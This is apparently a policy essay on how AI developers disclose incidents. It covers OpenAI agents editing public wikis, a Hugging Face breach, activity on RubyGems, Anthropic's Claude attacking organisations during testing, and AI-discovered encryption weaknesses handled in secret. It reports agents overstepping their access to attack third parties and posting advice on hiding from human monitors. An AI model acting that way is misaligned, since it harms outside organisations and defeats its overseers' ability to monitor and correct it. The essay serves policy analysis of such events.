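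OpenAI acknowledged the wiki edits on September 5. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had treated the Hugging Face breach as a security incident, with established rules for telling those affected. It said it had classified the wiki edits as "misalignment", where a model acts against its developer's intentions, and that it had traditionally described misalignment in research publications. It had already published several accounts of agents using the internet in unintended ways and thought this case was similar. The company added that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting such events.

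The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Nobody is known to have stolen anything from the wiki, and the episode would have been hard to hide for long because the evidence was on public websites. Willison said a cover-up made no sense to him for that reason. But a general statement in a research publication does not help someone whose website is filling with strange pages. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, said OpenAI had not contacted him, according to Euronext. Like the therapists in *Tarasoff*, OpenAI could have warned one identifiable person without telling the public.

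The wiki edits fit the state definition no better than the breach did. Some of the agents' messages contained advice on hiding from human monitors, which makes it easier to argue that the agents were deceptive. But few people would accept that editing an old wiki demonstrates a materially greater risk of mass death.

It is unclear whether OpenAI reported the edits to the EU. On September 7 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that an incident report had arrived. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* took this to be a report on the wiki. Euractiv later wrote that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face breach but not the wiki. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) refers to "an incident report from OpenAI", which fits either version. Because the reports are confidential, readers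 cannot even check whether one exists.

Within days, independent researchers reported a third case, in which OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software library, in May. OpenAI said the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. It said it could not confirm the claim that they had looked for security flaws to exploit. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company, but the Commission told Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal report.

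OpenAI disclosed the breach after a victim had already announced it, but did not promptly disclose the edits, which nobody had yet traced to the company. Two cases are too few to establish a habit, and the breach was also much more serious than the edits. Still, one would expect this pattern from a company that discloses incidents mainly when others are about to find out. A clear legal duty to disclose would make it easier to judge why a company stayed silent.

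### Pressure for stronger rules

After the Hugging Face breach, two Democratic members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). He promised hearings if Democrats won the House of Representatives in November. They won and will take control in January 2027.

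Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU. If so, that would support mandatory reporting, because European officials had legal backing for their questions, while the two congressmen had only sent a letter. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that the American transparency laws would not cover these events. He said legislators should expand the laws so that the public hears about the next such event, whichever company causes it.

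On September 16, 2026, OpenAI responded by announcing a voluntary framework for reporting misalignment faster, and it disclosed further cases. The Future of Life Institute (2025) had looked for the company's procedures for reporting serious incidents and found no information, so the framework is a real improvement, but OpenAI decides what it covers and can change it. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that OpenAI also endorsed the Illinois law, which has stronger auditing rules than California's but the same narrow definition of an incident.

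In Crowell & Moring's view, the three state laws now amount to a national standard, because the leading developers operate in all three states and Congress has not passed its own law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a growing consensus around publishing safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI. But the states have also all copied the same gap into their laws.

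The EU went further. In October, its AI Office began asking OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks on other organizations, and lawyers questioned whether the Act reached that far (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude model got online during testing and attacked three organizations. By early December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, according to unnamed sources quoted by Bloomberg and cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Publicly, the Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

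### What a share prospectus has to disclose

Investors have a stronger right to hear about a company's risks than most people exposed to those risks. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, US securities law required it to publish a prospectus describing the main risks of investing. If a prospectus contains a materially false statement, or omits a fact needed to keep it from being misleading, buyers can sue without proving that the company meant to deceive them.

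For an AI developer, those factors can include harm its models might do, if the harm could lead to lawsuits, new regulation or lost customers. This is public disclosure, because anyone can read a prospectus. A company can first show its draft to the Securities and Exchange Commission in confidence, as Anthropic did, but must publish it at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors.

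The test under securities law is whether a reasonable investor would consider the information important. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that would cost its victims $100 billion, and the company could be made to pay at most $10 billion of that. The victims' expected loss is $100 million, but the company's is only $10 million, which might barely affect its share price. Securities law protects investors, so it covers danger to other people only to the extent that the danger threatens the company's value.

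Prospectuses also tend to list many risks in general terms, because a company is more likely to be sued for leaving one out than for including too many. Securities rules discourage boilerplate that could apply to any business, but they don't require test results or an account of each incident. A reader may therefore learn that a model could behave in unintended ways, but not how often it has.

### The case for confidential reports

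Companies may be more candid if their reports will not appear in the next day's news. American pilots can report their own mistakes and near misses to a program run by NASA, which removes identifying details before publishing what it learns. The aviation regulator generally does not penalize a pilot for an unintentional violation reported this way. The program collects incidents that would otherwise go unreported, and other pilots can read about them.

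Arnold and Llerena would let AI companies combine and anonymize some reports for the same reason. At present, a developer that volunteers information attracts more criticism than one that says nothing, so OpenAI's rivals could respond to its detailed August report by writing shorter ones. Anonymity would work less well for AI than for aviation because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of companies with the most advanced models. Readers could often guess which company was involved.

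Another reason is that a full account of an incident may reveal trade secrets, such as how a company trains its models or what it plans to release. Some details are also dangerous to publish right away. OpenAI's agents had found previously unknown flaws in other companies' software, and OpenAI told the makers privately so that they could fix them. Publishing those flaws on July 21 would have helped attackers. OpenAI and Anthropic later placed similar restrictions on their findings about encryption.

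These reasons justify withholding particular details, and some apply only for a time. Once the maker has repaired a flaw, attackers gain much less from reading about it. None of these reasons justifies hiding from the public that an incident took place, roughly how serious it was, or whether the developer has fixed the cause.

### The case for outside scrutiny

Confidential reporting also depends on the developer noticing the incident and admitting that it qualifies. Outsiders, not regulators, found the wiki edits and the activity on RubyGems. Publication of the first discovery prompted other people to search the internet for similar traces and gave them an idea of what to look for. Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers who exposed the wiki edits, said that her group had credible evidence of agents on 23 more sites and warned that nobody knew the full extent.

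Officials may also lack the means to use what they receive. Arnold and Llerena worry that reports could sit in a state agency with little authority, and they criticize state laws that restrict the sharing of companies' internal risk assessments. They note that many of the best questions about the Hugging Face breach came from academics, critics, employees of rival companies, and even OpenAI staff. Few of these people would have seen a confidential report.

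A developer can let outsiders examine an incident without publishing everything about it. OpenAI asked two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both nonprofits that study AI risks, to examine the breach. The researchers published their own report, but OpenAI set the terms of the review. It covered roughly the week of the breach and left out a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own systems that continued after that week. The researchers had only a few days on site.

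Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Nolan that these terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. David Krueger, who teaches at the University of Montreal, said such groups depend on the companies for access and have to consider how much they can criticize them without losing it. He wanted dozens of independent people to have as much time and access as they needed. That could expose trade secrets, but accident investigators in other industries handle confidential material under legal duties to protect it. An investigator with a legal right of entry would not need to stay on good terms with the company.

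## Weaknesses in encryption: the disclosures of November and December 2026

People who depend on encryption usually learn of a flaw in its mathematics only if whoever found the flaw discloses it. Such a flaw leaves no trail like the pages on public websites that let independent researchers trace OpenAI's agents. In late November and early December 2026, AI companies disclosed two sets of findings about flaws of this kind. Anthropic showed one set to outside experts and then published it. Anthropic and OpenAI reported the other privately to the US government, which told the public that the findings existed but not what they were.

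### What encryption protects

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Online banking, private messages, hospital records and critical infrastructure all depend on it, as the Associated Press explained in *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (ABC News, 2026). Much of it relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve. RSA, for example, relies on the difficulty of finding the two large prime numbers that multiply to give a known number. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different problem and can use shorter keys. A powerful enough quantum computer could solve both problems, though nobody has built one.

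The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has therefore issued post-quantum standards, which are methods designed to withstand both quantum and ordinary computers. The main ones use lattices, regular arrangements of points in hundreds of dimensions. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, suggests picturing a lattice as thousands of points on a huge sheet of graph paper and then adding dimensions. To break the encryption, an attacker must in effect find the lattice point nearest to a given position, which is easy in two dimensions and extremely hard in 500.

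### Lattice findings that experts saw first

Anthropic privately showed its lattice findings to several cryptographers in November, according to *How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026). *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the US government also saw them before publication. Anthropic published the findings on November 30, and the outside experts, who called themselves the Cryptography Incident Review Group, published their assessment.

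Anthropic's AI had found a new way for a quantum computer to attack certain "structured" lattices. The structure makes encryption faster and keys shorter, but it also gives an attacker patterns to exploit. The review group concluded that the new attack would need more computation than attacks already known against ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the two main lattice standards. Those older attacks are themselves infeasible. Anthropic said the results had no practical consequences for today's systems but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices".

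Rumors spread before any of this was public. On November 26, *Nature* published a story speculating about a potentially devastating breakthrough. Someone posted a link to the review group's new website, which listed eminent cryptographers and promised a statement. People began to suggest that AI would soon settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answer can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Knodel points out the irony that a group set up to give calm advice had fed the speculation by announcing its existence.

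The rumors were a drawback of staged disclosure, but they could be corrected after publication. Cryptographers could then read the papers and explain that the attack needed a machine nobody has. Some complained that Anthropic had overstated the result's importance. With the H5N1 papers, outsiders had to wait months before they could read the research and respond.

Anthropic had published code-breaking results before. In July its Mythos Preview model broke small test versions of HAWK, a candidate for a future signature standard, in a few hours on one server. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) says that no deployed system was affected. Both the HAWK and the lattice findings were fairly easy to publish because an attacker could do little with them, so they do not show that a company would publish an attack on encryption people were using.

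### The weaknesses that nobody would name

According to Anthropic and OpenAI, the second set of findings concerned weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. Their researchers had found these weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| From the summer | AI companies and the US government discussed the companies' progress in private |
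| October and November | Anthropic, then Google, paused AI research on breaking encryption, according to Reuters' sources |
| November 30 | Anthropic published its unrelated lattice findings |
| December 2 | The National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. It and two other agencies also issued a calmer statement, and eight technology companies endorsed the government's advice |
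| December 3 | NIST issued a short statement |
| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their models had found the weaknesses |

VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not cracked encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. This stayed secret for months, and the NSA then issued its warning sooner than the companies had expected.

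The warning was confusing. In its notice, NSA called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In the joint statement the same day, NSA, the White House cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote that recent AI advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". The statements are compatible, because a threat can be serious without being immediate. But they had different audiences, and a bank manager who read only one would have got the wrong idea.

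The word "immediately" made matters worse. The NSA wanted operators to begin at once by listing where they used the old methods, the first step in months or years of work. R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) called the added urgency welcome but "slightly alarmist", and warned that trying to *finish* immediately would cause outages. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which all eight companies signed, did not clear this up. It consists of two sentences supporting the government's guidance.

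NIST (2026), which sets the civilian standards, followed with a statement late on December 3. Soghoian (2026) summarizes it in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. NIST said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards, urged organizations to adopt them faster, and promised an earlier date for retiring the old ones. It did not identify the weak algorithms. When it expressed confidence, it referred to the research Anthropic had reported, which Soghoian takes to mean the lattice papers, so the statement did not seem to address the private findings.

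Two days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards. They planned to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years ahead of schedule. They did not name any algorithm, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

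### What outsiders worked out

The weak algorithm had not been named publicly, but people tried to guess which it was. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, inferred from the methods singled out in the NSA's guidance that the undisclosed discovery might be an attack by ordinary computers on common 256-bit elliptic curves. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *NSA Urging Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) that the NSA's advice had at first puzzled him, because the post-quantum methods are newer and less tested. He later added that a reliable source had told him P-256, a very common elliptic curve, was broken.

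None of this is confirmed, and even a true report could mislead people. Cryptographers call a method broken if any attack takes fewer steps than the method is supposed to require. For P-256, that number is about 2¹²⁸. An attack needing 2¹⁰⁰ steps would break it in that sense, but a billion computers each performing a billion steps a second would still take about 40,000 years. An attack needing 2⁷⁰ steps would take the same computers about 20 minutes. The public could not tell which of these attacks the discovery was closer to.

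Withholding the name therefore achieved less than it seemed to. A foreign intelligence service can read the NSA's guidance at least as carefully as Valsorda did. Ordinary companies could have made more use of a plain answer, but they had to choose between several experts' opinions. Meanwhile, Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, was telling people that they were reading too much into the advice.

### Markets and the fear of panic

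Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies "plunged" while cybersecurity stocks "soared", according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), an Axios report that gave no figures for either. Reuters linked a "dramatic decline" in bitcoin to the announcements of December 2. The connection is plausible because bitcoin's owners authorize payments with elliptic-curve signatures, and the NSA had told operators of national security systems to remove some methods that cryptocurrencies use.

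The warnings probably contributed to the fall in prices, but the fall alone does not show how large their effect was. The rumors about P versus NP, the lattice papers and the government's two statements all arrived within about a week. An event study like Hamilton's work on the Toxics Release Inventory would have to separate them, perhaps hour by hour, and allow for whatever else was moving prices. Falling prices can also force people who bought with borrowed money to sell, which pushes prices down further than the news alone would justify.

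If elliptic curves are weaker than people thought, bitcoin is riskier to own and selling some of it is reasonable, so a fall in its price doesn't prove that investors panicked. Judging whether they did requires knowing whether they were reacting to the danger or to the confusion about it.

Caputo and colleagues describe the statements of December 5 as an attempt to avoid repeating that confusion. The companies had consulted the government on what to disclose and when, and the White House promoted their statement alongside one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. "Bank accounts are not being drained. People don't need to hoard food," an unnamed official told Axios. The research on disasters suggests that officials probably had less to fear from mass panic than from confusing advice. The coordinated message was clearer about how urgent the danger was, but it still lacked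 guidance on which systems a hospital or a software company should fix first.

### Pauses, clearances and a "first look"

The government used its early knowledge to prepare a warning and to control the research. In the fullest account, Reuters reported on December 6 that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). Its two unnamed sources said that Google's work had nearly stopped in November, and one said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. VandeHei was less certain that every company had complied.

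According to the same sources, the NSA was considering further rules and had shared them with the companies:

- People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- The NSA would get a "first look" at significant code-breaking discoveries made with AI.
- Companies would limit their customers' ability to use AI to find weaknesses in encryption.

Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The government often requires clearances for people doing sensitive work on its behalf, but it has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science.

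In their joint statement of December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI defended testing their models on encryption as good practice and endorsed the argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. If Reuters' sources are right, much of the research had already stopped, and the statement did not tell readers so. Revealing a pause would not have helped an attacker find the flaw, so an information hazard does not explain the omission.

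There is a reasonable case for a temporary pause. China might steal the findings, as some intelligence officials feared, and a company cannot leak a discovery it has not made. The Data Encryption Standard, which the US government adopted in the 1970s, also shows that this kind of secrecy can work. Its designers at IBM knew by 1974 of a powerful technique for attacking ciphers. They strengthened the standard against it and, after talking to the NSA, kept the technique secret. Academic cryptographers did not publish it until around 1990.

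But keeping the technique secret protected only those who used the strengthened standard. Designers elsewhere kept inventing ciphers without knowing about it, and FEAL, from the Japanese telephone company NTT, proved very vulnerable. Keeping such a secret for 15 years would probably be harder now. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately, and two teams using different AI models attacked HAWK by different mathematical routes. One of Reuters' sources noted estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. The pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months.

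The NSA also has two jobs that can conflict. It protects American communications and breaks foreign ones, so a weakness that endangers everybody may be useful to it. The Atomic Energy Commission's two roles conflicted in a similar way. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden led to reports that the NSA had placed a back door in a random-number generator that NIST had made a standard. NIST later withdrew the generator. This history gives outsiders a good reason to want someone besides the NSA to see the labs' findings, though it doesn't show that the NSA misused them.

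VandeHei also reported that the government had rejected or pulled back several unreleased AI models, and compared its hidden involvement to "a secret regulatory regime". But he considered the handling of the encryption findings smart and proactive. Under Kant's test, officials could defend keeping a particular discovery secret if the rules for doing so were public, but here the public learned of the proposed rules from unnamed sources.

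### Four views on when to speak

Mallory Knodel, who writes about encryption policy, thinks people should wait for independent review before they comment. A computer-checked proof can be correct and still have little effect on real systems, so somebody has to work out what it means for them. In the lattice case, that took the review group's judgment. Knodel praises the group and blames "breathless commentary" and AI hype for the alarm.

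This is good advice for journalists and for companies with a result to announce, but it assumes that a review will end in something the public can read. Waiting makes sense only if the review has an end date, or at least a reviewer who will be free to speak. Readers who waited from November 26 until November 30 got the papers and an independent assessment, while the wait from December 2 until December 5 ended in another statement that named no algorithm.

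Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, argues that partial secrecy adds to panic. He says the experts who know about the private findings have had to promise not to discuss them, and would risk losing access to information about the biggest event in their field if they did. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk, and to have NIST speak for it publicly instead of the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust. He worries most about a rush to replace encryption without the years of planning and testing that preceded the year 2000 computer fixes.

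His proposal would not necessarily reveal the attack. An independent cryptographer could confirm which algorithms are affected, say whether larger keys would help, and estimate roughly how much computing power an attacker would need. The leaks about P-256 suggest that some of this information is likely to come out anyway, in a less reliable form. But a good cryptographer or an AI model may be able to reconstruct an attack from a few such facts. Disclosing the computing power needed or the effect of larger keys is riskier in this respect than naming the affected algorithms, which attackers could already guess.

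Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats how to disclose discoveries as a separate question from whether researchers should make them. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports coordination with security agencies and accepts that experts may need time to assess a dangerous finding. But she does not want governments to slow the research, because people come to trust encryption when it survives attacks, and nobody can confine mathematics to one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in more cryptography, though her argument doesn't depend on it.

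Her distinction is useful, but a "first look" rule doesn't fit neatly on either side of it. On paper, the rule would restrict disclosure rather than research, but a cryptographer who cannot show colleagues a result also cannot get their help in testing it. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reported that major companies and independent experts thought research controls would harm national security.

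Officials say companies and the government must act together. Clayton called their cooperation essential to national security, and the three agencies stressed that they had consulted the companies before judging the threat. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, largely agreed, saying on a podcast that deciding "who sees what when" was rightly up to the government. Unlike the others, officials can compare the findings with secret knowledge of what foreign code-breakers can do. That supports giving them an early report, but it does not explain why they should be the only ones to check it.

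### Why the rules for software flaws fit badly

Software companies already have a widely accepted way to handle dangerous flaws, called coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and sets a deadline, after which they publish the flaw whether or not the maker has fixed it. Google's Project Zero security team normally allows 90 days. The secrecy protects users while the maker repairs the flaw, and the deadline keeps the maker from using secrecy as an excuse to do nothing.

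AI has strained this system even for ordinary software. According to a ProPublica investigation republished by Techdirt, a Microsoft manager told a meeting that the company's engineers were in "a mad dash" to keep up with the flaws Anthropic's Mythos Preview was finding. In April 2026 alone, it had found 90 critical flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software. Even so, Microsoft knew it was responsible for SharePoint and could send its customers a fix.

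There is no single manufacturer to tell about a mathematical flaw, because thousands of organizations may have built the same algorithm into browsers, bank cards, cars and satellites. Telling all of them privately is nearly the same as telling everyone. Fixing the flaw is also a large job, since replacing an algorithm can mean changing protocols, software, hardware and firmware, the code built into devices (NIST, 2025). The US government has given its agencies until 2035 to finish replacing vulnerable algorithms, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems. A 90-day disclosure deadline would expire before many organizations had finished listing what they needed to replace.

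Messages that people have already sent are a further problem, because nobody can repair them. As the NSA warned, adversaries are collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. Suppose a hospital will need *y* years to replace its encryption, its records must stay private for *x* years, and an attacker will be able to break the old method in *z* years. All the records it sends from now on are safe only if

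*x* + *y* ≤ *z*

The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed this test for the threat from quantum computers, but it works for any future attack. If *x* is 5, *y* is 6 and *z* is 10, records sent in the last year before the hospital switches will become readable while they are still sensitive.

Naming the weak algorithm could change two of these numbers. If it helps the hospital finish two years sooner and the attacker succeed one year sooner, *y* falls to 4 and *z* to 9, and all the records are safe. If the attacker instead succeeds three years sooner, *z* falls to 7 and two years of records are exposed, so silence would have been better. The numbers are invented, but much of the dispute over secrecy is about whether disclosure helps defenders or attackers more. Only people who know the details can estimate that, and most of them cannot discuss it.

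The encryption case favors openness in one respect, because defenders can adopt the post-quantum standards without knowing how the attack works, just as health officials could prepare for H5N1 without the laboratory methods. The companies could therefore withhold the method for years and still tell people which systems to replace first. They could also replace the missing 90-day deadline with a public schedule, for example by promising independent review within three months and publication of the method once the most important systems have switched.

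Cryptographers have often published mathematical flaws long before anyone could exploit them. In 2005 a team led by the cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang announced a theoretical attack on SHA-1, a method for detecting changes to a file. Researchers first carried out a full attack in 2017, and NIST has set a deadline of the end of 2030 for retiring SHA-1. Publication gave everyone 12 years' warning, but many organizations did not use that time to replace SHA-1. AI may make the gap between theory and practice much shorter, so the SHA-1 case is weaker evidence for publishing an attack method today than it was ten years ago.

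### The government's own process

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to reveal software flaws. Under a charter the White House published in 2017, an agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public normally submits it to a board of intelligence, law enforcement and civilian agencies. The board weighs the flaw's value for spying and policing against how many people it endangers, how likely someone else is to find it, and how likely it is to be fixed. The board can tell the software's maker about the flaw, or keep it secret and reconsider later. The NSA runs the secretariat. The government's first public count, for 2023, included the 39 flaws it had disclosed but not those it had kept secret.

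Soghoian calls the scales of this process "tilted". Even a balanced board would be poorly suited to the encryption findings. Its main decision is whether to tell a product's maker about a flaw, but here companies had made the discovery themselves, and the US government had standardized much of the encryption. The process also binds agencies, not companies, and has no obvious way to decide whether a laboratory may brief an outside cryptographer or continue its research.

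The process does at least cover the right questions, including how likely others are to find the same flaw. The NSA did not mention it in its notice of December 2. If a board did weigh the labs' findings, publishing that fact and the board's general reasons would reveal nothing about the mathematics. Only people with access to classified information can answer Soghoian's further question of whether the NSA had found the weaknesses before the labs did.

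### What people outside the United States were owed

Much of the world uses the same encryption. NIST notes that many governments and international bodies adopt American standards, partly so that their systems can work together. A weakness in one of those standards therefore endangers a hospital in Nairobi as much as one in Chicago. The NSA addressed its notice to American national security systems, and the three agencies promised to keep "the interests of the American people front of mind".

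Britain got more information. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NSA briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, publicly confirmed that the discovery was "new" and "valid" but posed no immediate threat. This was a useful check by a second government, though a close intelligence ally is hardly independent. It also shows that officials could share the details abroad when they wanted to. A country that Washington spies on, or trusts less, could not count on the same treatment.

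The argument that elected officials should decide what to tell the public is weakest here. People in Kenya or Brazil cannot punish the US government for keeping a danger from them, as American voters can, and their own governments may know no more than they do. They also cannot assume that the NSA will put their safety first, since reading foreign communications is part of its job. A report to the US government could leave them worse off than no report if it gave the NSA a new tool and gave them no warning.

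Anthropic and OpenAI did not create the weaknesses, which had always existed in the mathematics, and they might argue that they therefore owe foreigners no more than any bystander would. But they built models that make such weaknesses easier to find, they sell AI to customers around the world, and they chose which government to tell. In the White House Accord they had also promised, in Clayton's words, to act in the interest of "the American people and the world".

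People abroad were owed enough information to protect themselves, but not the method of attack. They needed to know that the danger was real, which algorithms it affected, how soon to act and what to use instead. The public statements confirmed the danger and recommended replacements, but they were vague about timing and did not identify the affected algorithms. People could start moving to post-quantum encryption, but a small organization that can afford to replace only one system a year had no official guidance on which weakness made one system more urgent than the rest.

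The NSA's proposals could widen the gap. American AI companies employ foreign experts, who would need exemptions or have to give up key research. One of Reuters' sources said some non-American cryptographers might see their own work classified and lose the right to read it. Cryptographers abroad could respond by taking their next discovery to a different government or publishing it without telling anyone first, much as some countries might have stopped sharing flu viruses.
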